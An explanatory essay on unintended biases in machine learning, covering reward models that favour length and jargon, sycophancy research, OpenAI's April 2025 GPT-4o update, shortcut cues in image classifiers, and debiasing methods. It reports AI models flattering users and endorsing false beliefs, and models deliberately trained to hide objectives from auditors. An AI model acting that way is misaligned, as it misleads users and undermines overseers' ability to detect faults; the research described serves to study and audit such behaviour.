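For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared scores within each group. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly any better after training than before. Stack's figure is higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and couldn't get much longer.

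Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also favor longer answers. But such a bias can't fully explain the results, because the WebGPT model trained for length wrote only 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting away from the starting model discouraged padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

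The reward models seem to have learned to favour longer answers because length was easy to learn. Their confidence stayed low on most of the comparisons in their training data. When it was high, they usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of their high-confidence mistakes also came from doing so. Image networks also tend to rely on cues that are easy to extract.

### Changing one feature at a time

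A longer answer often contains more information, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that length itself raised the score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and ideally they differed only in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

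The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting. So their preference for lists seems close to what people wanted, unlike their preferences for jargon and vagueness. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

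In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. That preference is slightly weaker than the one in the worked example, yet the reward models learned a clear preference for jargon from it before anyone had optimised a language model against them. People liked jargon less in the controlled pairs than in the training data, probably because jargon in the original answers had often accompanied something else they valued.

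The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs. Two raters can have similar overall rates and still disagree often. For example, if a person and a model each choose the flattering answer at random half the time, they will disagree on about half the pairs.

The researchers used three commercial language models as judges. These models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with such judges may therefore introduce a preference that people don't have. But the sample is small and covers only single exchanges in English. Most of the questions about vagueness came from research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

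### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false belief. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages they wrote to invite inappropriate agreement. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model should have corrected or qualified a claim and did not. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models.

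Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these figures can be used to compare models under pressure but not to estimate how often ordinary users encounter the problem. The test also leaves out the newest models.

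Older assistants were more uniformly sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The 2023 and 2026 tests differ too much to compare directly, but the near-zero rates in 2026 show that a model can largely avoid this behaviour, at least on this kind of test.

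To find out whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were. They then fitted a statistical model to predict human raters' choices from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but more truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

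Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same lean in three collections of ratings.

| | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

They call the raters' lean toward agreeable answers weak and point out that it is often strongest where the user is right. They think this undermines the simple explanation that human ratings teach models to flatter. But they didn't train a model on these ratings, and a weak lean can have a large effect. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections, compared with 55% in the worked example.

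Optimising against a reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model had the opposite effect on an earlier Claude model, which repeated fewer of the user's mistakes and gave answers that depended less on what the user believed. The reward model gave higher scores to truth as well as to agreement, so the result depended on which answers were available and how the developers searched among them.

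Sycophancy can also come from automated judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on instructions that emphasised each of 20 values, and other copies on instructions that emphasised the opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause sycophancy, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows how a bias in grading can grow during training, but not how common this is.

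### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI intended the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was instead sycophantic, which OpenAI had already discouraged in its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

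In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, from 2 May, it said it had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

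Several checks failed to stop the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the company gave this more weight than the testers' doubts.

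The trial was not an independent check, because OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such trials. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test, just as a model that detects snow instead of snowmobiles does well on more photographs of snowmobiles in snow.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It also said that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The 2026 result about user profiles makes a broader effect more likely, although a short synthetic profile placed right before the question differs from how ChatGPT's memory works in practice.

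### Did the raters want this?

List formatting, and agreement with users who are right, can reasonably be defended as what people asked for. Raters chose longer answers, lists and agreement, and the users in OpenAI's trial liked the update. If the standard is the raters' own choices, a model that follows them has no bias.

It doesn't justify making a preference stronger than the raters' own. The raters in the worked example chose the short answer 45 times out of 100, but with λ = 0.04 the optimised model almost never writes it. A 55–45 split in favour of long answers could mean that everyone slightly prefers them, or that 55% of people always want them and 45% never do. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases, but in the second, nearly half of the users would almost always get the answer they like less.

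The most direct way to tell whether a reward model's preference reflects human taste or is an artefact of training is to compare answers that differ in only one feature. If the reward model chooses the answer with more jargon but people don't, the preference comes from training. Researchers can also remove the bias from the ratings and train again. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, the new model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 under ordinary RLHF. The simulated raters preferred the shorter answers in 57% of comparisons, so the extra length was apparently not what made Stack answers good. On RLCD, however, balancing only reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.67 to 0.62.

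Some choices are mistakes by the raters rather than tastes or artefacts. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote convincing answers that endorsed them and helpful answers that corrected them. Raters without internet access usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Someone who picks a false answer because it sounds convincing presumably wanted a true one. Letting the same raters check the facts would show which choices they stand by.

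A preference that a model has before it is trained on human ratings can't have come from those ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They measured how strongly a model favored its own answer over a wrong one, and how much of that lead disappeared when someone suggested the wrong answer. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1.5 points will change the model's answer if the lead was 1 point, but not if it was 2. A model can therefore change its answers less often just because it was more certain to begin with.

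Even the models that had only learned to predict text moved towards a suggested answer, more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But they mostly kept their answers after a bare objection, while every later version gave them up more often, even at the same level of certainty. Some of these later versions had been fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on human comparisons, so comparisons aren't necessary for this behaviour, though they may strengthen it.

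A rated preference may also depend on who the raters are and when they give their ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined ratings of answers to users who made invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, whose paid or recruited annotators come from five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. Timing matters because a thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction, and a user can sincerely like being told to quit a job but think worse of the advice a month later. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

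## Finding and removing an unintended bias

Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since at least 2023, but OpenAI's release checks for the GPT-4o update did not test for it. Measuring a bias is fairly easy once someone suspects it, but finding one that nobody suspects is harder. Most methods of removing a bias also require designers to already know which cue to act on.

### Testing a suspected cue

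In a paired test, researchers change one cue in an input, keep everything else the same and compare the model's two answers. Suppose we take 200 photographs of cows and camels and replace grass with sand and vice versa. If the model's answer changes on 36 of them, the swap affects 18% of its answers. Measuring only accuracy could hide this effect. If 20 of the 36 answers go from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

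Pasting an animal onto a new background can also leave traces that affect the model, so the test needs a control that makes the same kind of edit without changing the cue, such as replacing grass with different grass. If the control changes 6 answers, the switch from grass to sand probably accounts for about 30 of the 36 changed answers. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), an automated search that used simple pixel changes as its control wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits. With a control of the same type as the edit, it confirmed none.

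Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, ran a large test of this kind on ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. The researchers laid a similar watermark over every validation photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The average probability the model assigned to "carton" rose by only about 8 points, so confusion with cartons may explain only part of the fall. The watermark also covers part of each photograph, which may have lowered accuracy too. Larger models and models trained on more data generally lost less accuracy, but every model tested lost some.

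Paired tests can miss a bias when several unwanted cues point the same way. Suppose a model adds 0.5 for a cow and 1 each for grass, a fence and a cloudy sky, subtracts the same amounts for a camel and its usual surroundings, and answers "cow" when the total is positive. A typical cow picture scores 3.5. Replacing any one of the surrounding cues with its camel counterpart lowers the score to 1.5, so the answer is still "cow", but replacing two lowers it to −0.5. Testing one cue at a time would therefore change no answers, even though the model gives the animal the least weight.

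Alavi found the same problem in networks trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues. Counting changed answers revealed none of the cues in three of five runs, while measuring how far the model's score moved revealed all eight.

### Searching for an unsuspected cue

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Researchers now use his name for models that succeed by using an unintended cue.

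Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, looked for such cues in two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small patches. The researchers used a method that divides a model's score among the pixels:

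sum of all pixels' relevance = the model's score

A heat map of these values shows which parts of the image contributed most. For some horse photographs, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

The researchers then confirmed the bias with paired tests. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

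Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar ones. For horses it produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other equipment. The researchers had already seen the tag in individual maps, but the program also revealed a bias in the deep network that they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so it received photographs with padding at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network was using it to recognise aeroplanes.

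A person still has to decide which groups look suspicious. Heat maps also show which region of an image a classifier uses, but not which property of that region matters. An animal's outline and fur occupy many of the same pixels, so a map would not easily show whether the classifier relies on shape or texture.

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. Alavi's program compares images that the model gets wrong, or only barely right, with images it classifies confidently. Other AI models describe the differences and suggest possible cues, and the program runs a paired test on each. On bird photographs with two planted cues, a background and a watermark, the program identified both, though in one run it found the watermark only after dealing with the background. This approach would probably miss a cue that works on every available image, because such a cue causes no mistakes.

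### Auditing language models

A language model's bias may appear only with certain users or after several messages, so auditors usually have to question the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to favour what reward models wrongly reward, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams who did not know the objective then searched for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

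Human teams cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built models for it to examine. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deference to mistaken users and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into a language model using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

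With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied text for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool that altered the audited model's internal activity to make the model more honest reduced the rate to 22.3%. Models altered in this way often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults.

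The auditor often failed to use helpful tools or misread the evidence. For example, one model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for sycophancy. Some behaviours were hard to trigger. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, and ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. Another tool let the auditor have these models write the user's messages, and they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

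The auditor's success rate also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Real audits could be harder still, because deliberately implanted behaviours may leave clearer traces than accidental ones, and this auditor knew there was something to find. A more capable auditor might do better.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

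Most research on removing a bias uses datasets in which the unwanted cue is already known. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built one such dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. The type of bird and the type of background define four groups. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reports that 73% of the training images show land birds on land, 22% water birds on water, 4% land birds on water and 1% water birds on land. The smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 images.

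A model that classified birds only by the background would be right on 73% + 22% = 95% of such images, but wrong on every land bird over water and every water bird on land. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group and would be 0% in this case.

Standard training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. Suppose the loss is 2 on a group with 1% of the images and 0.1 on the rest. The average is 0.119, and halving the small group's loss lowers it by only 0.01. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. During training, their algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss. In the example, halving the small group's loss lowers the highest group loss from 2 to 1.

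Group DRO doesn't work well if the network memorises its training images. Once the network fits all 56 water birds on land, every group has almost no loss, so there is no high-loss group to prioritise. The researchers prevented this by stopping training early or by making the penalty on large weights up to 10,000 times stronger than usual. With the stronger penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for standard training.

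### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier weights and combines the features that earlier layers have computed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that standard networks learn useful features of the birds but give too much weight to the background. To test this, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a standard network, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any mismatched birds and backgrounds.

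They therefore kept the earlier layers unchanged and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This takes little computing time. Group labels record both the bird and the background. This method needs them only for the validation images, while Group DRO also needs them for every training image.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Images with group labels |
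|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (2019) | 97.0% | 63.7% | Validation |
| Equal sampling from each group (2019) | 95.1% | 88.0% | Training and validation |
| Group DRO (2019) | 93.5% | 91.4% | Training and validation |
| Standard (2022) | 98.1% | 74.9% | None |
| New last layer (2022) | 94.2% | 92.9% | Validation |

The 2019 results are from Sagawa and colleagues, who used the validation labels to choose the settings even for standard training. The 2022 results are from Kirichenko and colleagues. Both methods lowered average accuracy by about four points, which is unsurprising because the background indicates the correct label in 95% of the training images.

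When Alavi repeated the comparison, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, close to the original result, while group DRO gave 86.3%. But a new last layer can only use features that the network has already learned. The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, but the network in the cats and dogs experiment, which used four added cues, had not. Retraining only that network's last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to only 34%, compared with 81% for training the whole network on them.

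To remove a cue's influence using group labels, someone must first identify the cue. Alavi's program avoids this by finding cues from the model's mistakes and then retraining the model on edited images. It reached 93.5% on Waterbirds when it could use the exact background swaps that the benchmark allows, but only 80.0% when an image generator made the edits. Across the tests, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the program's check changed the type of background. The method therefore needs a reliable way to change a cue as well as find it.

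### Gender in "debiased" word vectors

Much of a bias can remain after one measure of it falls to zero. Word vectors represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. An influential method measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he", then set that position to zero for words that are not gendered by definition.

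A simplified example shows what this can miss. Suppose the first number is the position along the gender direction, and three words have the vectors

- nurse: (−0.5, 0.8)
- receptionist: (−0.4, 0.9)
- captain: (0.5, −0.7)

Setting the first numbers to zero leaves the second numbers, 0.8, 0.9 and −0.7. These still separate the words that leaned female, "nurse" and "receptionist", from the one that leaned male, "captain".

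In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested this method and another that tries to confine gender to a single number during training. They used an algorithm to sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups by similarity. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested whether it could predict the original leaning of 4,000 others, where guessing would be right half the time.

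| | Groups match original leaning | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Position set to zero: before | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Position set to zero: after | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Gender confined to one number: before | 100% | 98.65% |
| Gender confined to one number: after | 85.6% | 96.53% |

These are strong results, but they concern the most heavily gendered words. Some of those words would probably group together even without stereotypes, because they share a topic such as sport or clothing. A classifier can recover gender from the vectors, but that doesn't prove that every system built on them will use it. Image networks, similarly, may contain information about shape and still classify images by texture. The experiment does show that a system could use gender even though the vectors pass the original test.

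The percentages describe two methods for word vectors and provide little evidence about current language models. *AuditBench* offers a loose parallel from 2026, although its training was meant to conceal behaviours rather than remove them. Models trained not to confess did so much less often, but they still showed the behaviours. An auditor who only asked the models about themselves could conclude that the behaviours were gone.

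### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Li and colleagues argue that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen a model's reliance on others, much as hitting one mole in the game Whac-A-Mole makes another pop up. To study this, they built UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the vehicle in 95% of pictures. Both match in 90.25%, and neither does in 0.25%.

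They report that even methods designed to combat shortcuts reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on another. Alavi saw this in a later run on the same dataset, with a method that trains a second model and gives extra weight to the examples the first one got wrong. The method removed the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds but increased the loss from misleading objects to 16.4 points.

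This can happen even if the model gives the remaining shortcut no more weight than before. Suppose it adds 1 for the correct vehicle, adds 1.2 if the background matches and subtracts 1.2 if it doesn't, and adds or subtracts 1.5 for the object in the same way. A sedan in a city beside a cow scores 1 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, so the answer is right. If we remove the background's influence, which had helped outweigh the cow, the score falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the answer is wrong. For a sedan in the countryside beside a cow, the score improves from −1.7 to −0.5, but the answer is still wrong.

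Alavi proves that in a simple model of this kind, neutralising another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower the accuracy of particular groups. His experiment with birds and watermarks followed this pattern. Neutralising only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Neutralising only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Neutralising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

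The effect was much larger with eight added cues. Neutralising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. The work is a preprint, and Alavi discloses using AI tools to help develop the theory and design the experiments, so it needs independent replication. But it supports the observation by Li and colleagues and gives a plausible reason for it.

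The effect may not be universal. *MiMu* (2025) found that when background and watermark cues appeared together, a model's performance fell between its performance with each cue alone. The paper suggests that the weaker shortcut may have reduced reliance on the stronger one, but that such interactions need further study. Training on stylised images also had mixed effects in Li and colleagues' watermark test. Compared with standard training, it increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 40 to 52 points but reduced the overall loss of accuracy from 26.7 to 17.3 points.

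### What a passed test shows

Passing a paired test shows that changing a particular cue in a particular way rarely changes the model's answers on inputs like those tested. It doesn't rule out occasional changes, because even if the true rate of change were 1%, a test of 300 independent pairs would have about a 5% chance of showing none.

Alavi gives a formula for how much error such a test can rule out. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, it is

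error on edited inputs ≤ ordinary error + share of answers changed ÷ (1 − share of faulty edits)

An edit is faulty here if it alters the object itself, so that the old label no longer applies. If the ordinary error is 2%, the edits change 3% of the answers, and 10% of the edits are faulty, then the limit is 2% + 3% ÷ 0.9, or about 5.3%. The formula assumes that the check for faulty edits doesn't favour some kinds of image over others.

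The limit applies only to the edits tested, each made on its own. Ten cues with two settings each can change in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and testing each cue separately covers ten of them. The limit also doesn't apply to a cue that nobody thought to change. As with the snow detector, more data of the same kind would not fill this gap.

A broader audit can search for unknown cues, but finding none is only moderate evidence that none exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden bias, and an audit would detect it 58% of the time, the best overall rate in *AuditBench*. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden bias only to about 30% (0.21 ÷ 0.71). At the 22.2% average detection rate for the hardest models, the chance would still be about 44%.

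## Whether the aim should be to identify biases or to eliminate them

No audit can show that a model is free of bias, and some biases help a model work, so it is not obvious that designers should try to remove every bias they find. Some writers treat biases as defects to eliminate, some want designers to identify and manage them, and some argue that designers should accept or even strengthen certain biases.

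### Three positions

The view that biases are defects often comes from how people define the word. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* quotes a systematic review by Ferraro (2024), which defines bias as "systematic error in decision-making processes that results in unfair outcomes". On that definition, elimination is hard to oppose. The view becomes controversial only when people extend it to every systematic preference. Lindloff and Siegert say that mitigation strategies typically try to eliminate bias by treating all groups equally, and Danks and London complained in 2017 that both popular and academic articles presented algorithmic bias as something to avoid. These descriptions come from critics of the view, and its supporters presumably don't want to remove the inductive biases that let a model learn at all.

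The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement standards, prefers to identify and manage biases. Its stated goal is to find better ways to identify, understand, measure, manage and reduce bias. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST Special Publication 1270), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) write that zero risk of bias is impossible and that some biases are purposeful and beneficial, such as those that help an online shop show customers what they like.

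Schwartz and colleagues divide bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and think developers focus too much on datasets and algorithms. A lender could balance its data perfectly and still have loan officers who overrule the model only for applicants they like. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), their guidance advises organisations to make a specific team or person responsible for bias, to assume that incidents will happen, and to focus on detecting and mitigating them instead of trying to avoid all risk.

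The closest successor is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, which covers AI risks in general. Its list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems includes being "fair with their harmful biases managed", so the aim is still to manage bias. Both documents are voluntary, and NIST is now revising the framework.

Hellström and colleagues go further and recommend "fighting bad bias with good". They discuss restricting which rules a loan model may learn, and they also say that the people who label its training data might approve applicants from a disadvantaged group "too often" out of kindness, which could be a good bias in some contexts. Relying on annotators' kindness to pursue fairness would be risky, though, because nobody could tell from the labels how large the adjustment was. Designers who want such an adjustment could write it into the objective, where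 others can check it.

Lindloff and Siegert argue that fairness can require a bias. They imagine a model that designs a school curriculum from data on every child in the world, with no group over- or underrepresented. The model sets one standard for everybody, including a physically disabled boy and a selectively mute girl. They conclude that a fair model would treat these children differently. One could equally say that the single curriculum is biased relative to the children's needs, so the example is more an argument against equal treatment as the only standard than an argument for bias.

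### Which biases to accept

Waters and Honenberger give the most detailed advice on this. They consider a bias usually good if it represents a real asymmetry in the world, reduces noise, or expresses a preference that people have adopted, such as making up for earlier unfairness. They would generally preserve or strengthen such a bias unless it causes more serious problems than it solves. They say a developer can eliminate a bad bias, mitigate it, or accept it as the best available outcome. The table gives some of their cases.

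| Bias | Advice |
|---|---|
| A network's behaviour depends on settings such as the learning rate | Possibly acceptable; try other settings and compare |
| A method reduces the influence of outliers | Possibly acceptable; check the effect on accuracy, including for particular subtasks |
| A language model trained mostly on English text has a Western outlook | Probably unavoidable; document it and allow for it |
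| More than half the faces in a training set are white | Generally unacceptable; collect more data, or limit conclusions to the people the data represent |
| A language model links "doctor" more strongly with "male" than with "female" | Unacceptable; retrain on better data or use human feedback |
| A model predicting reoffending has more false positives for African Americans | Unacceptable; reduce or stop its use until it is corrected |

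Most of this is sensible, but human feedback is a less reliable remedy than the table suggests, since training on ratings can amplify the raters' own biases. They are also too quick to say that no action is needed if a model for prostate cancer has a higher false-positive rate for men than for women. The difference itself is harmless, but the rate for men could still be high enough to send many of them for unnecessary tests.

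They also recommend separating what a model represents from what people do with it. A model of an unequal society should generally reflect that inequality, or it would be inaccurate. Its users should then prevent the inequality from leading to unfair decisions. This works if a person considers the prediction before making the decision. When a bank automatically rejects applicants below a certain score, nobody does this, so the bank has to build the correction into the score or the threshold.

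### Every learner needs some bias

The case for identifying biases rather than eliminating them has four premises. The most general is that a learner needs some bias because, as Mitchell argued, training data alone never determine what to predict about unseen cases.

The no-free-lunch theorem is a stronger version of this claim. David Wolpert published it for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search and optimisation in 1997. The 1996 version states that if every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on inputs outside the training data.

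The eight blocks are a small example of this. After five examples, the three unseen blocks can still be labelled in eight ways. One learner predicts that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Across the eight labellings, it gets all three blocks right once, two right three times, one right three times and none right once. That is 12 correct answers in 8 labellings, or 1.5 out of 3 on average. A learner that fits the same five examples but predicts the opposite for every unseen block also averages 1.5.

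The usual reply is that the labellings are not equally likely. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after one pixel changes, but most possible labellings of photographs have no such regularity. Even a slight difference in likelihood can give one learner a higher average than another. If "a cube" is twice as likely to be the true rule as each of the other seven, the first learner averages 15 ÷ 9 = 1.67 correct answers and its opposite 1.33. The theorem also counts only unseen inputs, so it leaves out the advantage a learner gets from remembering its examples when they come up again.

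So the theorem shows that a method's advantage on new cases depends on how well its bias suits the world, not that all learning methods are equally good in practice. The training data alone cannot establish that the bias suits the world, but one may have excellent grounds for assuming it does, such as the laws of physics or what doctors know about a disease. Waters and Honenberger add that a choice informed by such knowledge is biased only relative to all the rules that fit the data, and may be quite unbiased by ordinary standards of good reasoning.

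Every learner needs some bias, so a model can't be required to have none, but this doesn't justify any particular bias. A bank whose model wrongly rejects more women than men can't defend it on these grounds, because many other rules would also let the model learn.

### Whether a bias is bad depends on the use

A bias that helps in one setting can cause errors in another. Waters and Honenberger describe a transcription program, originally built for courts, that sometimes mishears ordinary words as legal terms. Favouring legal vocabulary probably makes the program more accurate in a courtroom and less accurate in a hospital. Similarly, a prejudiced bank's past loan decisions may be good training data for a model that predicts the bank's decisions, but not for one that advises the bank.

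Some biases, however, are bad in every use anyone would seriously propose. AdaIN's decoder lost detail from photographs even when there was no style to transfer, which served no purpose. According to *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Amazon's experimental recruiting tool penalised résumés containing terms such as "women's chess club". A historian might use that tool to study the company's past hiring, but no employer has a good reason to choose staff with it. Knowing that the tool is used for hiring is enough to condemn its bias.

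Models with many uses are harder to judge. The makers of a general language model can't know whether someone will use it to write fiction, where a stereotyped character may be harmless, or to rank job applicants. Waters and Honenberger suggest that developers state known biases on model cards, which are short published descriptions of a model's properties and limits. They also suggest that each user study the consequences of failure before relying on the model. This is reasonable, but it shifts work to people who may lack the data and skill to do it.

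### Fairness criteria conflict

Removing one kind of unfairness can make another unavoidable. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant its model flags as likely to default. The lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants. Half of group A would default, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable applicants flagged | 100 | 40 |
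| Precision: share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Detection: share of defaulters flagged | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate: share of reliable applicants flagged | 20% | 5% |

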